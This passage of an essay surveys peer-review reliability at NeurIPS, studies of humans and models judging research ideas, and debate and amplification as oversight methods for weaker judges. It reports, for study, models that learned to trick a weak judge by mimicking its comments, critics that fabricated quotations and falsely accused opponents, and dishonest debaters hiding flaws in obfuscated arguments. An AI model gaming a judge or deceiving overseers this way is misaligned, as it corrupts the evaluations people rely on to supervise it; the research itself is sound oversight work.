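The committees agreed on 679 papers, or 77 percent, accepting 99 and rejecting 580. Random choice would have produced 65 percent agreement, because each committee rejects most papers and the rejections often overlap. Actual reviewing closed about a third of the gap between 65 percent and perfect agreement. The 580 rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after reading their first reviews. Without those papers, agreement falls to 73 percent, compared with 61 percent by chance.

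The two committees agreed much less on which papers to accept. When one accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, so rerunning the process would have changed roughly half the conference program. A smaller experiment at the 2014 conference, with 166 papers, had produced almost the same result. Both committees accepted 22 papers, they disagreed on 43, and both rejected 101.

Leike's figure of 94 percent agreement is even less informative. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for a talk or spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Of these 54 choices, 26 were rejected outright by the other committee. Leike's figure probably comes from Beygelzimer and colleagues, who put the disagreement at 5.8 percent, although the counts in their table give 5.4 percent. Agreement was so high because both committees left 831 of the 882 papers off their lists.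 If they had each picked the same number of papers at random, they would also have agreed 94 percent of the time.

Leike also says that NeurIPS committees agree more than the people his company paid to compare chatbot answers, who agreed in 70 to 80 percent of cases. The comparison is misleading if the two answers were about equally likely to win. People choosing at random would then agree 50 percent of the time, so the paid raters' agreement was 40 to 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect, which is further than the committees got.

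The measurements support a weaker form of Leike's claim. The committees did much better than chance at deciding which papers to accept, with about 1 percent of the effort of writing them, so a few hours of reading helps separate stronger papers from weaker ones. The advantage shrinks as the standard rises. At the actual acceptance rate of about 23 percent, the committees had 35 percent fewer disagreements than random choice would have produced. If they had accepted only the papers they chose for talks and spotlights, about 3 percent, they would have had just 8 percent fewer, and breakthroughs are rarer than that. Committees choose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, though, so some of this disagreement may be about taste rather than quality.

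The organizers asked the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of the answers, the senior reviewers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

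### Whether the committees were right

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives an example: if committees accepted papers according to how many references they list, they would agree perfectly but choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence, who had organized the 2014 experiment, add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be better than consistent ones, because the same kind of paper is then not rejected every time.

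They also estimated how much of a review score is personal opinion, by treating each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + strictness of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Here "quality" means only the part of a paper's scores that its reviewers share. Quality had a variance of 1.28, reviewers' strictness or leniency 0.24, and opinion that other reviewers did not share 1.27. Once the organizers correct for strict and lenient reviewers, about half of the remaining variation is therefore unshared opinion.

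More reviewers should average out these differences. Under this model, the average scores of two committees with three independent reviewers each would have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, but the actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. The model may be too simple, or reviewers on the same committee may influence one another, so that their three scores carry less information than three independent ones. Adding reviewers also can't correct a mistake that they all share. Physicists in 1913 generally thought light quanta were a mistake, so a larger panel would have rejected the idea more reliably.

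Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations seven years later to find out how well the committees had chosen. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying strong ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

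Some of the difference between 0.05 and 0.22 may come from the narrower range of scores among accepted papers, the same effect that weakened the NIH correlations. But reviewers did only a little better when the form asked them directly whether a paper could have a major impact. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own assessments was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25, but it accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects clear writing, which also makes papers easier to build on.

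Citations measure a paper's influence on other researchers rather than its correctness. A low correlation between review scores and citations therefore shows that reviewers are poor at predicting which papers will matter, but it is little evidence of whether they can tell if an argument is valid. This limitation of citations is also a problem for developers who want to train models to predict them. NeurIPS reviewers had to combine rigor, clarity, originality and significance in a single score, and they may have disagreed mainly about how much weight to give each. Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring these qualities separately.

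Even people who know the work well disagree about its merits. The 2021 organizers also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. Co-authors have often spent months on a paper, so a lack of time or expertise probably doesn't fully explain why reviewers disagree. Authors also typically put their chance of acceptance at about 70 percent, almost three times the actual rate.

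Science can tolerate this much error partly because rejection is rarely final. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared in other venues, and other journals published all 14 of the highly cited medical papers. Lederberg thought it didn't matter that *Science* and *Nature* were sometimes arbitrary, as long as innovative work could appear somewhere. He also wanted researchers to have several sources of funding so that one skeptic could not veto a project.

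Resubmitting helps bad papers too. Suppose each committee has a 50 percent chance of accepting a good paper and a 15 percent chance of accepting a weaker one, which is about how often a second NeurIPS committee accepted a paper that the first had rejected. After three independent attempts, the good paper has an 88 percent chance of being accepted at least once, and the weaker one has a 39 percent chance.

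## Judging research ideas before the results are in

Unlike reviewers of a finished paper, an overseer who decides which of a model's research proposals to fund can't see any results, and a wrong choice may waste months of work. Several recent studies have tested how well people and models judge ideas at this stage. They compare the judgments with the results of running the experiments, with flaws that the researchers had planted, or, for novelty, with expert opinion. Most of the ideas come from machine learning, where testing one is relatively quick.

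### Ratings before and after the work

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. The researchers wrote new research ideas and rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each proposal included a motivation, a step-by-step plan and a backup plan. The raters found the AI ideas slightly less feasible but more novel. The average novelty scores were 5.64 out of 10 for the AI ideas and 4.84 for the human ones, according to *The Novelty Problem*, a blog post about the study.

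The next stage tested whether the ideas deserved these ratings. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Random assignment kept the stronger researchers from choosing the better ideas. Reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing who had written the ideas. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, list how far the average scores moved:

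| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas now ranked higher. The drop in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, since a plan can describe a benefit that never appears in the experiments. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because failure doesn't make an idea less new. The first raters may have mistaken unfamiliar plans for original ones, or the second group may have let poor results lower every score.

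Forty-three projects are a small sample, and the second set of scores is still opinion, although it is based on measured results. The human authors also wrote their ideas on the spot for the study, so these may not have been their best. But the first ratings were unreliable regardless of these limitations. Li and Chen report that the experts agreed on only 56.1 percent of rankings, while reviewers with complete papers to read agreed on 66.0 percent at NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9 percent at ICLR in 2024.

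### Predicting which result is real and which method wins

Some tests score predictions as right or wrong. To build BrainBench, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took abstracts from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each with a different result, such as an increase in place of a decrease (*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*). The judge has to pick the real abstract. Models averaged about 81 percent correct and human experts about 63 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. There were 171 experts, according to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Both groups were right more often when they were confident, which would help an overseer decide when to rely on them.

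The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each version's wording and counted the more probable version as its answer. The models did not explain their choices. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text running backward did just as well, so a high score need not involve anything like a scientist's reasoning. Authors also write the background of an abstract after they know the result, so the background may hint at the result.

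*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. The judge reads descriptions of two methods for the same goal, with the results removed, and predicts which performed better. Both methods come from the same paper and were compared on at least three benchmarks. The method that did better on more of them counts as the winner. At least one method in each test pair appeared after the model's training data ended.

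Wen and colleagues gave 45 of these pairs to 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent, slightly below chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises accuracy to 60.0 percent, but this overstates the experts' ability because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones by their scores on the same pairs. They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a literature search. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4 percent.

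The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between NeurIPS committees. That agreement did not make them right, and it was only a little higher than chance would produce. If five people each toss a coin, they agree with their own group's majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's own toss counts toward the majority.

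On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the trained system scored 77 percent, compared with about 52 percent for GPT-4.1 without the training. Wen and colleagues call the untrained models no better than random. That may be too harsh, because they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was correct both times, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent.

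Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning left its accuracy at 48 percent, so the successful version gives a verdict with no explanation. An overseer who used it would have to trust its record, which is thin for new ideas. On 33 comparisons from the Si experiments, which nobody had published, the system was right 21 times, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Each comparison set a new idea against an existing method, so always choosing the new idea, or always choosing the existing method, might also have scored above 50 percent.

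### Model judges and novelty

No benchmark can measure whether an idea is new, so the tests of novelty compare model judges with people. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) built RQ-Bench by using models to reconstruct 1,434 research questions addressed in 746 well-cited computer science papers. Other models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own.

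Two models and two experts in the field judged 50 of these cases. They compared the authors' question with the best of five from GPT-5.5 and said which was less obvious:

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

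The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were framed as gaps in the literature but were narrow, often amounting to a small change to one earlier paper. The model judges could detect this when asked about it in a separate comparison of the same 50 cases, where they rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources 82 and 90 percent of the time. But they didn't count narrowness against a question's novelty, and may even have rewarded it. When Sinhahajari and colleagues changed the instructions so that Gemini wrote broader questions, the average originality score from the Gemini judge fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3.

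Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness largely explains the experts' choices, because the first expert's picks matched the models' verdicts on narrowness in 72 and 76 percent of cases. But the expert and the models both chose the authors' question most of the time, so their choices would have matched in about 65 and 71 percent of cases even if they were unrelated. The experts also agreed with each other on the winner in only 60 percent of cases. They fairly clearly preferred the authors' questions, but it is unclear why.

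Model judges also don't always favor model-written ideas. Li and Chen took early versions of 26 research ideas and compared the version each idea's authors developed next with a model's rewrite of the early version, made in one attempt without searching the literature or running anything. A model put the authors' version into the same format as the rewrite and left out the results. Another model then judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

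The judge preferred the authors' version on novelty by 19 pairs to 3 and on excitement by 21 to 4. But it preferred the rewrite on feasibility by 16 to 8 and on expected effectiveness by 13 to 10. Overall, it preferred the authors' version by only 13 to 10, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few pairs. The result also does not show that the judge was wrong in the ten pairs where it preferred the rewrite overall. The authors had carried out their version, but nobody tested the rewrites, and some might have worked better.

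Li and Chen gave a second judge of novelty a literature search, expecting it to help, but the original authors' lead over the rewrites shrank to 13 to 9. The search found recent work close to the authors' specific claims. Several of the rewrites' claims were so general that the search found nothing to match them, and the judge accepted them as new.

### Finding one planted flaw

Model judges might be better at assessing whether an experiment can support its conclusion. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews focused on technical validity and covered novelty less than expert reviews did.

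*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a highly rated machine-learning paper, and the other is a copy with one added flaw. A typical proposal is about 1,050 words, and the flaw changes about 20 of them. With the most common kind of flaw, the experiment changes a second factor along with the one under test, so nobody could tell which caused the result.

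Claude Opus 5 picked the sound proposal for 77.9 percent of pairs regardless of which proposal it read first, compared with 25 percent expected from random guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66 percent of the time when each order was counted separately, but was right in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs, because its choice often depended on which proposal it read first.

An overseer usually has to judge a single proposal without a sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, it gave the sound one a higher score in only 68.8 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

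Some features of the test make the models look worse than they are. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. They also estimate, from a sample checked by people with graduate training in machine learning, that only 86 percent of the planted flaws are real and serious. But the test is easier than actual oversight, since real proposals can have several weaknesses that interact, and some can only be settled by running the experiment.

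The models often noticed the flaw but did not always give it enough weight to choose the right proposal. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92 percent of the time. On the harder pairs, models did better when the researchers told them that one proposal contained a flaw, and better still when the researchers told them the type of flaw. This supports the earlier argument against Wentworth that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody points them out, though that helps less if the overseer doesn't know which flaw to ask about.

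### What in the text misled the judges

The two proposals in a Tampered ML pair are about 98 percent identical, so general polish cannot explain the errors. Ebadian and colleagues read the models' explanations and found more specific causes. One was a preference for detail. A flawed proposal let information about the correct answers leak into the experiment, and the leak was stated openly in the text. The model noticed it but still chose that proposal because the sound one left the procedure unspecified. In another case, a model chose a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field. Models also repeated the flawed proposal's justification as if it were evidence.

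In one pair, the flawed proposal left failed runs out of its success rate. The model wrote that this "raises a red flag" when the sound proposal came first, but that leaving them out dealt with the problem "perfectly" when the flawed one came first. An overseer who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it convincing.

Citations can also count against an idea. In a pilot by Li and Chen, the judge marked down a proposal for citing a paper that had already reported something close to its main hypothesis. The judge gave more credit for novelty to competing proposals, which made bolder claims that nobody had checked against the literature. The pilot covered only three ideas, but its result has the same cause as the failed literature search, since an author who is precise about earlier work gives a judge more to object to.

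People have similar weaknesses. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the NLP experts often chose the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one. The trained model was less susceptible to this, but such cues still affected it. Across the 289 features tested, its accuracy averaged 81.3 percent when the feature favored the winning method and 68.5 percent when it did not. Fluency probably misleads judges as well. RQ-Bench's experts complained about questions that sounded like research gaps without being original, but the study did not vary the wording separately from the content.

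All these features are useful most of the time, because careful researchers have good reasons to give details, disclose compromises and follow established methods. A judge who relies on these features can therefore do well on average, at least until developers train a model on the judge's verdicts.

### The original authors as judges

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used judges far better informed than any weaker overseer. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would. One of the agent's papers scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. A repeat of one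 project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

Model judges did well in this case. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later raised. Their criticism did little good, because the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach.

The agents' own judgment was worse. They proposed directions close to those in the original papers, then dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. If those directions were good, these were false rejections made mid-project, and an overseer who saw only the finished paper would not know that the agent had proposed a better idea.

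The original authors knew they were grading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the papers unambiguously poor, and they have released project materials so that other experts can judge. Neither agent produced a correct answer that differed from the original authors' own, which would have been a harder test.

### From ordinary ideas to breakthroughs

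Nearly all the ideas in these studies are ordinary research, such as a new way to prompt a model or a method that beats another on a few benchmarks. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) finds that current systems mostly recombine known concepts or explore within an accepted framework, and rarely change the framework. So the judges had few if any breakthroughs to recognize.

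The accuracies can still give a rough idea of how useful a judge would be for finding the best of many ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r* between them. The judge then puts a random pair in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A judge with 64.4 percent accuracy has a correlation of about 0.44, and one with 77 percent accuracy has a correlation of about 0.75. Given 100 ideas, the first judge would place the best one in the top ten about 40 percent of the time, and the second about 80 percent. Either would be useful to a group that can test only ten ideas. But the calculation assumes that the judge is as good with exceptional ideas as with typical ones.

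A judge trained on past outcomes, whether benchmark results or later citations, learns what has usually worked, so it may be worse at judging exceptional ideas. A model scores well on BrainBench by picking the less surprising result, which is normally the real one. A model trained only on the genetics of the early 1940s might well have chosen a version of Avery's abstract in which the hereditary substance was protein. A judge that prefers conventional practice would also underrate a sound experiment of an unfamiliar kind. But an idea that is far better than its rivals might be easier to pick out than the winner of a close comparison, and none of these studies can rule that out.

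Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, come closer to testing surprise. They ask a model what it expects in a life-science problem, then show it evidence that conflicts with its answer, including some they altered to create the conflict. But they score the hypotheses the model then writes. A model that writes a poor hypothesis might still recognize a good one, so the test doesn't establish how well it judges hypotheses.

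A fair test to fill this gap would need a model trained only on text from before the discovery, and would present the correct idea alongside its contemporary rivals. Asking today's models about light quanta or continental drift would not work, because their training data includes how those disputes ended.

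## Debate and amplification with judges who know less

Most of the judges in those studies had no help. In debate and iterated amplification, a judge gets help from models that may know far more than the judge does. If that help works well enough, the judge might recognize a breakthrough it would have rejected alone.

### One debate, step by step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A model writes a large change to a program, and a person, the judge, has to decide whether to accept it. A second model, the critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, claiming that a shared library called there does not behave as the trace shows. The first model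 cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge settles the debate by looking up the version, without reading the program.

Each reply in a debate narrows the dispute. If two debaters disagree about a million-step computation, and the critic can always say which half contains the error, 20 halvings isolate the disputed step.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the formal result from 2018 that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE with a judge limited to polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more. A typical problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game. With 10 options per move and 40 moves, there are 10⁴⁰ possible games. Two debaters play one of them,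 and the judge checks who won. If the first player can force a win, an honest debater on that side wins whatever the opponent does.

"Optimal play" is a strong assumption, because the honest debater has to find the winning moves, which in the original theory could take an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, the first model would have to document every piece of the code.

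### Experiments that hid a text from the judge

The best-known positive results come from reading comprehension. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories in front of human judges who had not read the stories. The judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

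These judges lacked information that a debater could supply by quoting the story, and with a few hours they could have read the story and answered without help. A judge who rejects a breakthrough, however, often already has the text. The physicists who doubted light quanta could read Einstein's paper, but they had no concept that reconciled light quanta with interference.

Later in 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges and added tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, in which the judge could see everything. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but on these tasks it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

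*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes another inconclusive experiment. Leike's team at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs, then asked people to decide whether programs were correct without running them. People who read the model's critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The earlier experiment, in which critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws, measured something easier, since a person can find more flaws and still reach the wrong verdict.

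### Experiments that hid nothing

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, showed judges a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle with a stronger model's answer and asked whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the stronger model argued for its answer. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

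In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself and the debater could solve 62.5 percent, and debate raised the judge's score by 14 points. This is good evidence that a debater can help a judge who could not have done the work. But each puzzle comes with solved examples, so the judge could test any rule the debater proposed.

In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own. In one pairing, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own check fell from 67–82 percent without a critic to 16–31 percent with one. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit in any pairing, so almost all the benefit came from a single critique.

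*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics closer to science. Its debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

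| Judge and kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human gain is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group happened to start below 50 percent, so people who answered by coin toss after reading would have improved too. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people answering correctly, and coin tosses would produce at least that many correct answers about 9 percent of the time. Among the models, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's loss was not.

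Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a false general belief about the topic, much like a scientist whose background theory counts against a discovery. In this condition, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13 percent to 8 percent and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4 percent to only 20 percent. The models were role-playing, though, and may have kept the false belief because they were instructed to hold it.

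Letting the judges discuss the debate helped only when the panel combined different models with different assigned personas. In those panels, judges in the minority gave up a wrong answer 27.8 percent of the time and a correct one 11.1 percent of the time. In panels of seven copies of one model, which resemble a scientific field whose members all trained in the same paradigm, they gave up a wrong answer only 8.6 percent of the time and a correct one 16.5 percent of the time.

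In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger model widens. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in four games between the two. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but the rates for all four games fell as the overseen model grew stronger.

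None of these experiments tested research-level science. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal, but they leave this for future work.

### What critics learn from a weak judge

Those debaters had no training for the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to trick the judge, for example by writing text that looked like the judge's own comments. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic and reached 77.3 percent when the model was trained with the answer key.

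The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques, and with no length limit it won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words or less prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the other model had misread the problem.

In one of their smaller experiments, the most relevant to breakthroughs, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic based on the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones well. When the reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Being able to recognize a correct solution did not enable the critic to convince a weaker judge of it, even in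 mathematics, where the judge could check the steps.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate also has a problem that better debaters would not solve. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither side can find, even though both may know it exists.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. The honest debater has to say which claim is false, but no known method can find the factors of such a number in a reasonable time. Whichever range the honest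 debater picks probably contains no factor. The dishonest debater then divides that range in the same way, and the judge eventually checks a small claim that is true.

In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the fast test. The difficulty arises when the judge cannot follow the debaters' reason for knowing that an argument is wrong.

A judge cannot escape by checking every step. Suppose a correct argument has 500 steps, and the judge assesses each one correctly 99 percent of the time, independently. The chance that all 500 assessments are right is

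0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or less than 1 percent. On average, five sound steps will look wrong. To judge the whole argument correctly 90 percent of the time, the judge would have to be right about 99.98 percent of the steps.

Debate was supposed to avoid this by having the critic choose the step worth checking. If the critic can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, the judge cannot tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one that the critic opposes. A judge who treats them the same way will either accept the obfuscated argument or reject the sound one. The dispute over Mochizuki's proof is easier in this respect, because Scholze and Stix could name the step they objected to.

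### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that smaller claim, and a person judges the last claim. The prover's reward increases with the size of the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction.

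Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error is at most 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover.

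An honest prover can count on winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts cause only small errors about the whole. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρε*

where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. The chance of this is at most 4*ε*, so *ρ* is 4. In an argument with 500 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 500, since a 0.2 percent chance of error at each step is enough to make a mistake somewhere certain, if no two errors ever occur together. For arguments that fragile, the method has no advantage over checking everything.

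Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject unstable arguments because the judge cannot tell the correct ones from the obfuscated ones. This helps keep the judge from accepting wrong arguments, but it also means rejecting some correct ones. Long proofs are affected most, though Lean can check those. The method is better suited to empirical science, where conclusions often rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

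The first version of the main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then joined the paper as authors.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, acknowledge that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments. In the comments, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the method does not solve her original examples. She wanted a way to accept large, fragile arguments when the debaters would know where any flaw was. Jacob Pfau suggested testing questions of research taste, such as whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. But only the debaters would see the proof, so this test would also hide a text from the judge.

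Another commenter asked what happens if human judges share a systematic bias. Irving replied that this can break the approach and called it a big issue, though he thought there might be debate rules that withstand some kinds of systematic error. A shared paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, could be such a bias.

### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related doubt about amplification. He questioned whether many people who each work briefly on a problem could together understand something, such as calculus, that none of them had time to learn. A large enough group could carry out any computation if its members acted like transistors and followed rules they did not understand. But then their good judgment would no longer protect the result, because nobody would know what the group was computing.

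Christiano replied that a group can share any knowledge that somebody can write down formally. Each person can keep track of a different condition that a theory must satisfy. He thinks calculus is not a counterexample, because intuition only helps people reach conclusions faster than they would by working through the formal rules.

Christiano's answer about creative insight matters more for judging. He said the group could replace a stroke of insight with a huge search that generates candidate solutions and evaluates each one. He conceded that this only turns the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of evaluating solutions securely. The group would therefore still need a reliable judge, even if it no longer needed anyone to have the insight.

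A huge search also makes judging harder. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million, and the search produces a billion candidates, one of them correct. The evaluator will accept about 1,000 wrong answers along with the right one. Christiano hoped to divide the evaluation into parts as well, for instance by checking separately whether a hypothesis predicts well and whether it does anything harmful.

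Critics of amplification argue that a person who cannot tell real expertise from prestigious fakery probably cannot choose the right adviser either, and would face the same problem in choosing someone else to make that choice. One defender proposes sending the undivided question to many teams that criticize one another's work. Science already works roughly this way, and physicists still took almost two decades to accept light quanta.

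Yudkowsky's challenge is weaker for judging ideas than for discovering them, because a judge receives an idea that somebody has already put into words. General relativity in its final form was a set of equations that a group could divide up and test. Light quanta, proposed in 1905, and continental drift, proposed in 1912, had no comparable theory behind them.

### The drift dispute as a debate

Suppose an advocate and a critic debate in 1926 whether the continents have moved thousands of kilometers. Both are as able as today's best models but know only what people knew then. The judge is a careful scientist from another field.

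If the advocate defends Wegener's whole book, the critic can attack the tidal force that Wegener proposed as a cause of continental drift. The judge checks Jeffreys's arithmetic, finds the force ten billion times too weak, and decides for the critic. The flaw is real, but the judge has also rejected Wegener's correct claim that the continents moved.

A better advocate would drop Wegener's proposed forces and dates and argue only that the continents had moved, without claiming to know why. The critic would then have to explain the matching rocks and fossils on separate continents, probably with sunken land bridges. The advocate could reply that continental rock is too light to sink, which the judge could check against gravity measurements. The critic might then cite the supposed glacial deposit near Boston. Neither side could have dated it reliably, so the judge would learn little from that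 exchange.

The critic's strongest argument would be that the rock under the continents was too strong to let them move. The advocate could reply that Scandinavia was still rising by up to a centimeter a year because its ice sheet had melted thousands of years earlier, so the rock below must flow, though very slowly. This would answer that objection, but it would not identify a force that could move the continents.

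The judge would then have to decide how much the missing force matters. With the invented numbers used earlier, the geological evidence raises the odds of drift from 1:19 to about 33:1. The judge should therefore favor drift unless the lack of a known force is at least 33 times as likely with fixed continents as with moving ones. The advocate could argue for a low figure by pointing out that physicists had confidently underestimated the Earth's age by a wide margin before they knew about radioactivity. But neither side could settle the figure by citing a fact that the judge could look up.

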